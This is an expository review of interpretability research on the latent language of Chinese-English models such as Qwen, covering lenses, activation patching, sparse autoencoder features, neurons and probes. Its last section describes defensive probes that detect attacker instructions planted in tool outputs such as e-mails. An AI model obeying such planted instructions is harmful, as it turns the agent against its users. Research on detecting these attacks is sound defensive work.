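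The evidence against that claim is also limited, because He and colleagues fitted several lenses per language only on Ministral. On Qwen they fitted one per language at each sample size, so we don't know how often two English lenses would disagree there. The low rates on Ministral (1–10%) suggest that chance differences between samples explain little of the disagreement in that model, but Qwen may differ.

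The split between Latin and Chinese script was also less common when He and colleagues used 300 texts per lens, although the lenses disagreed on the top token about as often as before. Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts, and we can't tell how common the split would be at that size. Testing this would be slow, since fitting one lens on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a single graphics processor, which implies around 110 hours for 1,000.

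English and German lenses gave different readings at layers 21 and 26 about as often as Chinese and English lenses did, even after He and colleagues excluded words that are similar in English and German. An English Jacobian lens and an English ridge lens, fitted on the same text, had different top tokens for 49–92% of prompts, so the fitting method can affect a reading as much as the fitting language does.

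Fitting a lens on equal amounts of both languages would not remove the influence of the fitting text, since the lens would still average two different conversions. Reporting which readings hold across lenses would be more informative. If English words still ranked highest on a Chinese prompt with a lens fitted only on Chinese, the fitting text could not explain them. The readings from the 39 prompts where the script changed fail this test.

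### Longer token vectors get higher scores

The logit lens has a bias of its own, which it shares with every lens that uses the unembedding matrix. Suppose a hidden state gives "flower" a logit of 5 and 花 a logit of 4. Considering only these two words,

$$P(\text{flower}) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^4} \approx 0.73$$

and 花 gets the other 27%. It would be natural to conclude that the state points more towards English. But a logit depends on the length of the token's vector as well as on its direction:

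$$u_t \cdot h = \|u_t\|\,\|h\|\cos(u_t, h)$$

If the state is at the same angle to both vectors, but the vector for "flower" is 25% longer, the logits can still be 5 and 4 (4 × 1.25 = 5). The 73 to 27 split would then be due entirely to the difference in length and wouldn't show that the state is closer in direction to "flower".

In Qwen, output vectors differ in length between languages. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues studied why models sometimes insert a word from the wrong language in *Language Confusion Gate*, and found that tokens in Latin script and in Chinese or Japanese characters make up most of the longest 5% of output vectors. This group, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, is not the one that studied Qwen1.5.

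In one example, Qwen3-8B translated an English sentence into Hebrew but put the Chinese word 更加 (even more) in the middle of the translation. The model gave 更加 a probability of 26.2%, against 20.4% for the most probable Hebrew fragment. The Chinese word's vector was 53% longer than the Hebrew fragment's (1.64 against 1.07).

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector:

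$$\frac{u_t \cdot h}{\|u_t\|} = \|h\|\cos(u_t, h)$$

The length of the hidden state is the same for every token, so the corrected scores rank tokens by angle alone. After correction, the Hebrew fragment led with 43.8%, and the top ten tokens were all Hebrew. A small filter trained using the corrected scores blocks tokens from the wrong group of languages. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of confusion with Chinese or Japanese from 4.5% to 0.1% on a translation test.

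They applied the correction to the model's output, but the logit lens uses the same vectors at every layer. The bias should therefore raise English and Chinese words relative to Hindi or Arabic ones. It could explain some of the English that Tamo and colleagues found in Qwen3 on Hindi and Arabic prompts. But the vectors' lengths don't change between layers, so they can't by themselves explain a switch from one language to another. They also can't easily explain why English led on Spanish and French prompts, because all three languages use Latin script.

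It is less clear whether the bias favours English over Chinese, since both have long vectors. In the Hebrew example, the vectors for the three tokens from other scripts had similar lengths, 1.64 and 1.73 for the Chinese words and 1.63 for the Latin fragment "dé". Researchers could check by repeating the lens counts with cosines instead of logits. Uncorrected logits are the right measure for predicting what a model will write, because the model itself uses them. Cosines, which depend only on the angle between vectors, are better for judging which language a state lies closest to.

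### Words that a lens can miss or misplace

A lens can only return tokens, and a model's vocabulary may have no token for a Chinese character such as the 准 in 准备 (preparation). The model then writes the character as three bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. 准 shares its first byte with 4,095 other characters, including 国 (country) and 好 (good). If the lens gives that byte a high probability, the state may be close to 准备 or to any of thousands of unrelated words. The Jacobian lens in its basic form has the same limit, because each of its directions stands for a single token.

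Words that Chinese and Japanese share, such as 学生 (student), don't identify the language even as whole tokens. This matters little if the only candidates are Chinese and English, but on a Japanese prompt a shared word could reflect either a Chinese pivot or ordinary Japanese processing.

Romanised words, which are spelled in Latin letters instead of their native script, cause the opposite problem. They look like English or like meaningless fragments, and a list of only the English and native-script words omits them. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found many of them in the last layers of English-dominant models. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, pieces of the romanised Hindi word "darwaza", such as "aza", appeared before the Hindi script did.

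Saji and colleagues tested five Indian languages, Georgian and Chinese, searching the last ten layers for any romanised piece of the answer with a probability above 0.1. Their main results were for Gemma-2-9B. For most of the languages, such pieces appeared in at most 1% of cases when the model generated the first token of a word, but in up to 20% of cases when it generated the last. Most studies of latent language examine only the first token of the answer, so they would detect little of this effect even if they counted romanised words.

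Chinese was the exception, as Saji and colleagues didn't find the effect when they romanised the Chinese answers as pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. They suggest this is because Chinese characters don't spell out sounds and models were trained on a relatively large amount of Chinese. The number of tokens per word may also matter, since the effect was strongest at the end of words split into multiple tokens, and many Chinese words have only one or two characters.

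Hidden pinyin probably doesn't explain the English readings in Llama-2 or Gemma. Saji and colleagues didn't test a Chinese–English model, but Qwen has even more whole Chinese words in its vocabulary and should rely less on pinyin. This is still worth checking, because pinyin without tone marks is easy to mistake for English. For example, 门 (door) is written "men".

### Chinese words inside Qwen on English prompts

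Qwen's vocabulary also includes Chinese tokens that contain a whole phrase, which may make Chinese more visible in a lens reading. He and colleagues list 作为一种 (as a kind of), 工作需要 (the job requires) and 也是中国 (is also China), each of which is a single token in Chinese but would need several in English. A lens that returns one token at a time can therefore show some ideas in Chinese that it can't show in English.

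This may help explain why the Jacobian lens showed Chinese tokens for "what does this mean", such as 什么意思, when Qwen3.6-27B read ambiguous English sentences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports this result alongside its replication of that paper's core claims on the same model, and calls the lens useful but limited. The researchers had fitted their lens on short passages from the Pile, which is mostly English, so Chinese fitting text is unlikely to be the cause.

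These tokens seem connected to the model's behavior. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. When the researchers steered it away from the direction for "what does this mean", it replied with facts about nutrition. Steering away from random tokens had little or no effect. Merely removing the direction from the hidden states generally had no effect, which suggests the lens direction only approximates whatever the model uses.

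Another token, 大概率 (most likely), appeared when a question had several reasonable answers. When asked where John went to get more pencils, the model usually listed several possibilities. When steered away from 大概率, it answered that he went to the stationery store.

The researchers suggest that Chinese tokens appear so often because a single Chinese token can carry more meaning. On this view, Qwen represents something like "the meaning here is unclear", and 什么意思 ("what does this mean") is the nearest token available. This explanation is plausible for 什么意思, which has no single-token English equivalent. It is less convincing for 大概率, because "probably" means much the same and almost certainly has its own token.

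A result from the plain logit lens raises the same difficulty. He and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-2B as the model read the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it". At layer 18 of 24, the top token was 最差 (worst), although "worst" was still three words away. English has an equally short word for this, so the density of Chinese can't explain why the token was Chinese. But the top token one layer earlier, 也是中国 (is also China), was unrelated to the sentence. With so many Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, a single apt one could be a coincidence.

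The steering experiments compared the Chinese directions with random ones, which can't show whether the Chinese wording matters. A better comparison would use English tokens with the same meaning, such as "probably" for 大概率. If steering away from "probably" made Qwen commit to one answer just as often, the Chinese token would be one of several labels for a shared concept. If only the Chinese direction worked, that would be much stronger evidence that Qwen represents this concept in a specifically Chinese form.

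## What do patching experiments show about language and concepts?

Activation patching doesn't require choosing a lens, because the model's own later layers turn the copied state into a word. If a state copied from a German prompt leads the model to write the right word in Chinese, those layers were able to use that state, regardless of what a lens would have shown.

### The output language arrives before the concept in Llama-2

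In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test the concept space that Wendler and colleagues had proposed for Llama-2. They paired translation prompts in the same format as the "fleur" prompt, each with five solved examples. In one pair, the donor prompt is to translate the German word "Buch" (book) into Italian ("libro"), and the receiving prompt is to translate the French word "citron" (lemon) into Chinese (柠檬). The two prompts share no language or concept, so it is easy to tell what the copied state supplied.

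Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the last position, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. They then added up the probabilities of all tokens with which an acceptable answer could begin. They took the answers from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin" and "boutique" would both count as French for "shop". In Llama-2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31, the most probable output changed twice:

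| Layer of the patch | Most probable output | What the donor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for lemon) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" | The output language and the concept |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model must have taken Italian from the copied state and the concept of a lemon from the receiving prompt, and that concept had not yet reached the last position. So by layer 12 the last position holds something like an instruction to answer in Italian, and the concept appears there from about layer 16.

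The early layers are harder to interpret, because later layers can overwrite a patch before it affects the answer. Dumas and colleagues tried donor prompts that paired random words in random languages, a task with no right answer. Copying states from these prompts at layers 0–11 did not lower accuracy, but copying them from a prompt that contained only a label and a quotation mark did, starting at layer 4. Later layers therefore use the early state, but apparently only as a marker for where the answer goes, which any prompt in the same format provides.

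### Averaging one concept over five languages

This order of events is compatible with two accounts of the concept itself. In the first, a state contains the meaning $z_C$ and the language $z_\ell$ as separate parts:

$$z = z_C + z_\ell$$

In the second, the state represents the German word "Buch" as a unit, with no separate part for the meaning. The model would then need a different procedure for each pair of languages, such as one for German to Italian and another for French to Chinese.

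To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, where the model computes the word's meaning before it reaches the last position. That transfer happens over several layers, so they replaced the state at layer $j$ and at every layer after it. With a donor prompt that translated "Buch" from German to Italian, the model now wrote 书, Chinese for "book", as long as the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. If it began later, the meaning of "lemon" had already reached the last position.

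Both accounts allow that result, so to distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues replaced the single donor with an average. They took five prompts that translate the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean, and averaged their states. If the model represents meaning separately from language, the meaning is the same in all five states and averaging preserves it, while the language parts are mixed together. If each state represents a whole word, the average is a mixture of "Buch", "boek", 书, "libro" and "книга". The model would have no way to translate such a mixture into Chinese, and the probability of 书 should fall.

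Averaging states from prompts in different languages raised the probability above its level with the single donor. Averaging can also help by removing noise, so Dumas and colleagues tested averaging five German-to-Italian prompts for the same word, with different solved examples in each. This brought no improvement, which means the gain came from mixing languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote. German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, so a state built from that word alone might represent the wrong meaning, but Spanish "castillo" can only mean a castle.

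The average had an unfair advantage because one of its five input languages was Chinese, so a fifth of it came from a prompt containing 书, the word the model had to write. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a concept, copied the average into a prompt for a dictionary definition, and had Llama-2 write one. The definitions were about as close to BabelNet's in meaning as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or closer. None of the prompts averaged for the French definitions contained French, so the model could describe a concept in a language that had contributed nothing to the patched state.

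### The same tests on Qwen1.5

Averaging improved translation in Qwen1.5 7B, as it did in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama-2 70B and Aya-23 8B. For Chinese–English models, this improvement is better evidence of a shared concept space than similarity between hidden states, because the model had to use the averaged state to produce a specific word. A language-neutral space would also explain why Zhang, Gao and colleagues saw no English stage in Qwen1.5, although they tested other sizes of the model.

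In the first experiment, with "limone", patching Qwen1.5 at a group of layers again changed the language without changing the concept, but the probability of the mixed answer peaked lower than in Llama-2 7B. Llama 3 and Mistral also had lower peaks. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models compute the output language and the concept in overlapping layers, so that fewer layers have one without the other. The two would still be separable despite this overlap. If they weren't, averaging over languages should have made Qwen1.5's translations worse, but it improved them.

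### What averaging leaves open

A shared space that leans towards English would pass the averaging test as well. Suppose every state contains the same English lean $e$, whatever the language of the prompt. The average over five languages is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + e + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + e + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the lean is still there in full. Subtracting one state from another cancels whatever they have in common, as it did in the error-spotting direction from Qwen3-4B, but averaging preserves it. The test can therefore show that a concept doesn't depend on the input language, and nothing about which language's words it lies nearest to.

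A model that strictly pivots through English could also pass this test. If it had already turned all five words into "book" by the relevant layers, their average would still be "book". If it sometimes got the English word wrong, the average would also beat a single donor, because the correct translations would outweigh the occasional errors. Only a comparison with an English donor would count against the pivot, and Dumas and colleagues used German as their single donor. Liu and colleagues did compare their average with an English vector, but they tested figures of speech, not word meanings.

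The choice of words also makes it hard to rule out a pivot through English. For the definitions, Dumas and colleagues started from 200 picturable words in a Basic English list, so every concept had an English word and passing through English would have lost very little. They acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts and nothing like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. For Qwen, the Chinese words for an elder and a younger brother would be a more practical test.

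Successful patching from a prompt in another language may also be weaker evidence for a single representation than it seems. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* describes patching between separate models, each trained on one language, without any fitted conversion between them. The copied states still shifted the second model's predictions towards related meanings. These models can't have built one space together, so similar training must be enough to make their states partly compatible. The experiments on Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 were a much stricter test because they required the exact word, but they are still better evidence that representations are compatible across languages than that they are identical. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) applies the same kind of patching during a model's training, which can show when this compatibility develops.

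### Four donors that separate language from content

Single words leave little room to separate what a model says from the language it says it in. Qian and Scherrer worked with whole sentences that exist in many languages, and looked for ones that a model translates badly in one direction and well in another. It might fail on a sentence from Norwegian Nynorsk into Chinese, for example, but succeed on the same sentence from Swedish into English. They then copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run. If the translation improved, the successful run had supplied something that was missing, and they used four kinds of donor to find out what:

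- The matched donor is the state from the successful run on the same sentence.
- The shuffled donor comes from a successful run on a different sentence.
- The mean donor is the average over all successful runs, rescaled to the usual length.
- The difference donor is the mean of the successful runs minus the mean of the failing ones. The researchers added it to the existing state instead of replacing that state.

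Only the matched donor contains anything about the sentence in question. If all four donors have the same effect, they must be supplying something general, such as the output language. If only the matched donor helps, it is supplying content. The mean donor averages many sentences in one translation direction to keep the language, whereas Dumas and colleagues averaged one concept over many languages to keep the concept.

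Qian and Scherrer used 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both directions have the same target language, so a patch can improve only the content. In six of the other fifteen, the donor's target language is English. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

In Gemma-3-4B, patches with English-target donors had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the average gain against the English reference rose from 6–8 points to about 30 for all four donors. Whether the state came from the right sentence made no measurable difference. At layer 17, states from the right sentence began to produce larger gains than states from the wrong one. In the pairs that share a target language, a state from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.79 points, while one from the wrong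 sentence made it 2.35 points worse.

The final language came later. To locate it, Qian and Scherrer used pairs of closely related targets, with Swedish donors for prompts that should end in Nynorsk and Russian donors for prompts that should end in Ukrainian. The same three stages appeared in all the models they tested:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
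| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the switch to English | −0.02 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the content layer | +4.43 | +3.63 | +2.06 |

In all three models, English appears one layer before content, but this gap is clearer in some models than in others. Llama's outputs turned to English gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small but statistically significant advantage at layer 13. Qwen's advantage at layer 18 was not significant, but it was larger than Llama's, so some content may already be present there. The jump to 3.63 points one layer later still supports the view that English comes first. A short gap also fits the findings of Dumas and colleagues, who saw lower "limone" peaks in Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 than in Llama-2 7B, where language and concept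 were about four layers apart.

Qian and Scherrer tested the content stage with reading-comprehension questions that a model got wrong in one language and right in another. In Gemma, with the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same layer therefore matters in two quite different tasks. But each answer is a letter from A to D, which is the same in every language. The copied state may have held an answer the model had already chosen, such as "B", in which case the result would not show how the model represents the meaning of the passage.

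The last row of layers is based on much less evidence. In Gemma, the Swedish donors changed the language of at most 12% of outputs, and the Russian donors at most 8%. The layer reported for each pair is the median over only the outputs that changed. Qwen's figure of 28 comes from the same two pairs, which have 81 and 112 sentences. If Qwen's outputs changed language about as rarely as Gemma's, that figure would be based on fewer than 20 sentences.

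### Is the early signal an English default?

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default in which the state leans towards English before the model selects its output language. But every donor used to obtain the layer numbers for this stage came from a run that was supposed to end in English. These donors could have carried an ordinary instruction to write in English, as the donor in the "limone" experiment carried an instruction to write in Italian.

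The difference donor makes this more than a theoretical worry. Let $e$ be an English default that is present in every run, and let $t$ be whatever is specific to the target language. For a donor that should end in English and a receiving run that should end in Chinese, the difference is

$$(e + t_{\text{en}}) - (e + t_{\text{zh}}) = t_{\text{en}} - t_{\text{zh}}$$

A default that all runs share cancels out of this difference, yet adding the difference switched Gemma to English about as well as replacing the whole state did. The effect at layer 16 therefore comes from something that distinguishes English-target runs from the others. A shared default could not cause the switch, because the receiving run would already contain it.

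Other evidence does suggest that English has a special position. In Gemma, donors with most other target languages took effect only at layers 22–24, so English can act several layers before a language such as Hindi. The logit lens also showed English when the target was another language. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the output. Some of this may come from the English source sentence, so translating from Chinese would be a cleaner test.

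The early signal may not be specific to English. Qian and Scherrer describe Gemma's early group as high-resource languages in Latin script, and in one of their pairs the donors came from Russian-to-German translation. If German switches as early as English, then an early switch would reflect a language's script or how common it is in the training text. Attempts to break the signal down into sparse-autoencoder features also failed. Adding and removing the features associated with each language produced English in only 0–5% of Gemma's outputs, compared with 76–97% for the matched, mean and difference donors. The same method failed in Qwen, but we can conclude little from that because the autoencoder reproduced only 45–73% of the state.

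A better test of a default would use a receiving prompt that names no language. If a layer-18 state from a run that should end in Chinese made Qwen continue such a prompt in English, the English could only have come from a default. Schut and colleagues' blended prompts came close to this test, but their models didn't include Qwen. Until someone runs such a test on Qwen, the patching results support the idea that English takes effect early. They also support the English readings that Tamo and colleagues got from Qwen3 with the logit lens, but less strongly than the word "default" implies.

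### Does Chinese switch early or late?

In Gemma, Chinese behaves like Hindi rather than English. When Qian and Scherrer copied activations from English-to-Chinese translation into English-to-Khmer runs, the switch to Chinese came late and affected at most 44% of the outputs. This is consistent with logit lens results, where the probability of Chinese characters rises at layer 24. Gemma isn't a Chinese–English model, though, so this is roughly what we would expect.

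Qian and Scherrer included the same Khmer and Chinese pair in their Qwen3.5 experiments, with 336 sentences, but they report no switching layer for it. We therefore don't know whether Chinese switches early or late in Qwen, and we can't assume that it switches at layer 28. A switch near layer 18 would suggest that Qwen treats Chinese much as it treats English, as we might expect if it has two latent languages. A switch near layer 28 would suggest that English alone has a special position, despite all the Chinese in the training text.

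In three of the six pairs with English-target donors, the receiving run was supposed to produce Chinese. At layer 18 of Qwen, donors that replaced or shifted the whole state put 50–79% of outputs into English, depending on the pair and donor. This is indirect evidence that in many runs Chinese was not yet fixed as the output language by that layer, or was fixed so weakly that a single English state could displace it. However, these were translations from Kashmiri, Ukrainian and Nynorsk that Qwen did badly, and Chinese may be fixed earlier when Qwen handles the source language better.

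None of the 22 pairs puts a Chinese-target donor into a run that should end in English, so we can't tell whether Chinese could displace English equally early. Such pairs are hard to find because the selection rule requires a sentence that the model translates well into Chinese and badly into English. An experiment that doesn't depend on failed translations could avoid this problem. *Translation Heads* (2026), for example, uses separate corrupted prompts for the target language and for the translation itself, and its tests include Qwen3 and English-to-Chinese translation.

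### Why the order of stages differs between studies

Dumas and colleagues found that language comes before concept, while Qian and Scherrer found that English comes first, then content, then the final language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found a third order in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* by patching models as they completed factual statements. A fact such as "The capital of France is Paris" has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). Their decoder-only models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), have the same general design as Llama and Qwen. The donor prompt was always in English, and Chinese was not among the other languages.

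Fierro and colleagues used three patching experiments at the last token position to separate the steps in recalling a fact. First, they copied the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". Patches in the middle layers produced "Berlin", so the state carried over the relation, while the subject still came from the receiving prompt. Next, they copied an English state about the capital of France into a Spanish sentence about France's official language. Middle-layer patches often produced the capital in Spanish, "París", so the state carried over the relation but not the output language. Finally, they copied the same English state into a Spanish sentence about the capital of Germany. Patches in somewhat later layers often produced the English spelling "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín", so the state at those layers specified the relation and the output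 language, but not yet the object.

The order was therefore relation, language, object. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their own result, but the two can be reconciled fairly easily. The relation specifies what to do with the subject, not the meaning of the answer. The object corresponds to the lemon, and it comes after the language in both studies. Fierro and colleagues describe the state at the last position as a function vector, an encoded instruction that later layers apply to the subject. In a translation prompt, that instruction is to give the word in Italian, so the model has little to work out beyond the language.

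| Study | Models | Language in which the donor run should end | Order at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Italian | Language, concept |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM, EuroLLM | English | Relation, language, object |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma-3, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.1 | English | Language, content |
| Qian and Scherrer | Same | Swedish or Russian | Language only after the content layer |

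Only the last row does not fit the pattern. One possible reason is the donor's language. Italian and English are both common languages in Latin script, and in the main experiment on Llama-2, Chinese appeared only in the receiving prompt. With a Chinese donor and an Italian receiving prompt, the language might have arrived after the concept in Llama-2 too. The languages in the last row are also closely related to the ones they had to replace, which could make the switch harder.

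How the switch is measured may also matter. Dumas and colleagues looked at the first token of a single word. Qian and Scherrer patched the model only while it computed its first token, let it write the rest of the sentence unpatched, and then identified the language of the whole output. A donor could turn the first word into Russian and still count as a failure if the model then returned to Ukrainian. Counting first words and whole sentences separately would show how much of the late stage comes from this difference in measurement.

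The language of the donor prompts also limits what the factual experiments can show about English. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and convert the answer to the target language in late layers, and it tests facts in six languages, including Chinese. "Berlin" in the middle of a Spanish prompt would fit that proposal, but it would also fit an instruction to answer in English, because the donor prompt was English. A Chinese donor prompt asking for the capital of France would separate the two explanations. If the patched state carries an instruction, the model should answer the Spanish question about Germany with 柏林, the Chinese for Berlin, whereas if the model recalls facts through English, "Berlin" should still appear at some layers. Qwen would be a good model to use here, since it recalls facts well in both Chinese and English.

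## What do Chinese and English share inside the model?

Patching a whole hidden state moves the meaning, the output language and anything else the later layers need all at once. To find out what Chinese and English share, researchers have to take the state apart, and they mostly look at neurons, features and probes. A neuron is a single unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately. A feature is a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A probe is a direction that a researcher fits to detect one chosen property. Researchers call any of these shared if it responds to the same thing in both languages, but each study uses different criteria, which affects the results a good deal.

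### Chinese features in Qwen3

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen team has released for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each layer has its own autoencoder, which represents the residual stream at a given position as a sum of 50 or 100 features from a dictionary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. A researcher can find the features for a language by comparing each feature's average activity on texts in that language with its average activity on other texts, and keeping the features with the largest difference.

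Two of the team's examples involve Chinese. In one, a Qwen3 model received an English prompt and unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer. A feature for Chinese was among the most active in that answer, and when the team suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In the other, the model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and when the team activated a feature for classical Chinese, the continuation changed to a classical literary style.

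Qwen3 has directions that are specific to Chinese, and some of them affect what it writes. But both features concern the form of the output, and a model that worked entirely in English and translated at the end would need such features too. Both are also single examples that the team chose. Qian and Scherrer could not switch the output language of Qwen3.5-9B with features from the same collection, although the dictionary they used reproduced the hidden state poorly.

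The obvious next step is to count the Chinese, English and shared features in these dictionaries. As with a fitted lens, the result would depend on the training text, because a dictionary trained mostly on English would probably learn few features for Chinese. The Qwen team trained its autoencoders on in-house pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on the open dataset FineWeb-Edu. Other researchers can reproduce that set, but FineWeb-Edu consists of English web pages, so it is a poor basis for comparing the two languages. A fair count would need a dictionary trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English text.

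### Which layers hold shared features in Llama 3.2 1B?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) counted features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, using texts in 15 languages, including Chinese. For each feature, they measured the share of each language's tokens on which it was active, rescaled these shares to add up to one, and calculated their entropy, much as Harrasse and colleagues did for their small models.

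This measure, called language activation probability entropy, runs from 0 for a feature that is active in only one language to about 2.7 for one that is equally active in all 15. Other researchers devised it for neurons, but Andrylie and colleagues applied it to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

They added two rules. First, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. Second, they assigned it to every language in which it was at least half as active as in its strongest language. For example, a feature active on 40% of Chinese tokens, 15% of Japanese tokens and almost no tokens in other languages counts as specific to Chinese. If it were active on 20% of Japanese tokens, it would count as shared between Chinese and Japanese.

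Of about two million features, 540 were specific to one language, and most of these were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues interpret this as supporting the view that early layers convert each language into a common form and late layers convert it back.

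The frequency rule removes most features before language is considered, so the count of 540 out of two million doesn't show that Llama shares almost everything between languages. A feature for flowers would fail the rule whether it was shared or only Chinese, because it would never be active in 98% of sentences. The features that pass are closer to grammar and style. One of the English ones responds to filler words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs in conversational text, and another to numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing. The layer pattern is therefore of little use for finding where the model shares concepts such as "flower".

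These autoencoders also decompose what each feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. Anything an early layer adds can stay in the stream without a later layer adding it again. The stream could therefore hold the most shared material in the middle layers even if the early layers added much of it.

Andrylie and colleagues also multiplied the language-specific features by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. In deeper layers, the highest-scoring tokens increasingly belonged to the feature's own language. In shallower layers, they were more generic, and often English or a mixture of languages. Such readings are noisy in early layers, but they illustrate a problem for the whole debate, which is that a lens shows only which words a feature resembles, not what activates it. A feature can respond almost only to Chinese text and still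 lie nearest to English words.

### What the neurons that produce a translation respond to

Li, Cao and Liu (2026), in *FFN Lens*, worked backwards from the answer to the neurons that produced it. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on translating single words and on filling in a missing word in another language. A feed-forward network's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$F = \sum_m \alpha_m v_m, \qquad \alpha_m = \sigma(k_m \cdot r)$$

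Here $r$ is the incoming hidden state, $k_m$ determines what neuron $m$ responds to, $v_m$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Li and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much each one raised the right answer's score, measured as the dot product of $\alpha_m v_m$ with the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. They kept only a few neurons at each layer (about 40 in Llama). Then they projected $r$ onto the span of those neurons' $k_m$ vectors and decoded the result with the unembedding matrix.

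When Llama translated the English word "small" into Spanish, the reading at layer 23 consisted of unrelated fragments such as "respir" and "ihad". At layer 26 it contained words for "small" in English, German, Vietnamese and Chinese. By layer 30 it was mostly "pe", the beginning of "pequeño". Li and colleagues call these stages latent translation, semantic mapping and self emphasis. They use "latent translation" for layers where the input has no readable connection to the source or target word, although the name suggests that the model is translating into a hidden language.

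They found the same three stages in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. For Spanish and French answers, latent translation appeared in about 10 layers on average, semantic mapping in 2.3 to 2.6, and self emphasis in 1.4 to 1.8. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the first stage took up 5.2 to 5.7 layers and each of the others about two.

We would expect a long unreadable stage from a language-neutral space, but it could also mean that the information is in a form the unembedding matrix can't decode. The English words in the second stage are not surprising, since English was the source language in the translation examples. But Llama also produced Chinese words for "time" while translating "time" into Spanish "hora", and an English-dominant model presumably doesn't route English-to-Spanish translation through Chinese. The Chinese tokens that researchers have seen inside Qwen on English prompts are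 therefore weaker evidence for a Chinese pivot. They may only mean that several languages' words lie near a shared concept.

### Does a probe trained on Chinese work on English?

A linear probe scores a hidden state $h$ as $z = w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ trained so that states with a chosen property score higher than states without it. If a probe trained on Chinese text also works on English text, the model must encode the property along similar directions in both languages.

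Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-8B in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Their probes detect whether text the model has just received from a tool, such as an e-mail, contains instructions planted by an attacker. They built a Chinese copy of their English test environment with the same structure, and trained probes on English, on Chinese and on both. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random hidden state with planted instructions above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

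| Probe trained on | Layer | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 34 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The probe trained only on Chinese and the one trained only on English each perform almost as well in the other language. Memorised wording is unlikely to explain much of this, because the attacks, tasks and agent instructions in the tests were absent from the probes' training data. Qwen3-8B therefore seems to encode this property along much the same direction in both languages.

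That doesn't make the states themselves alike. Suppose every Chinese state is its English counterpart plus a fixed vector $c$, which might be a strong general lean towards Chinese. The probe's scores then become

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot c$$

Every score shifts by the same amount, so their order and the figure in the table stay the same. A probe could therefore transfer perfectly between two languages that occupy quite different regions of hidden-state space. Transfer is evidence about the differences between states within a language. The error-spotting direction in Qwen3-4B was similar, since a general lean towards English cancelled out of it. Transfer also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction that the probe has found.

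The probes transfer slightly better from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. On English text, the Chinese-trained probe scores 0.022 below the English-trained one, while on Chinese text, the English-trained probe scores 0.036 below the Chinese-trained one. Dong and colleagues also report that transfer from Chinese to English is more stable across layers.

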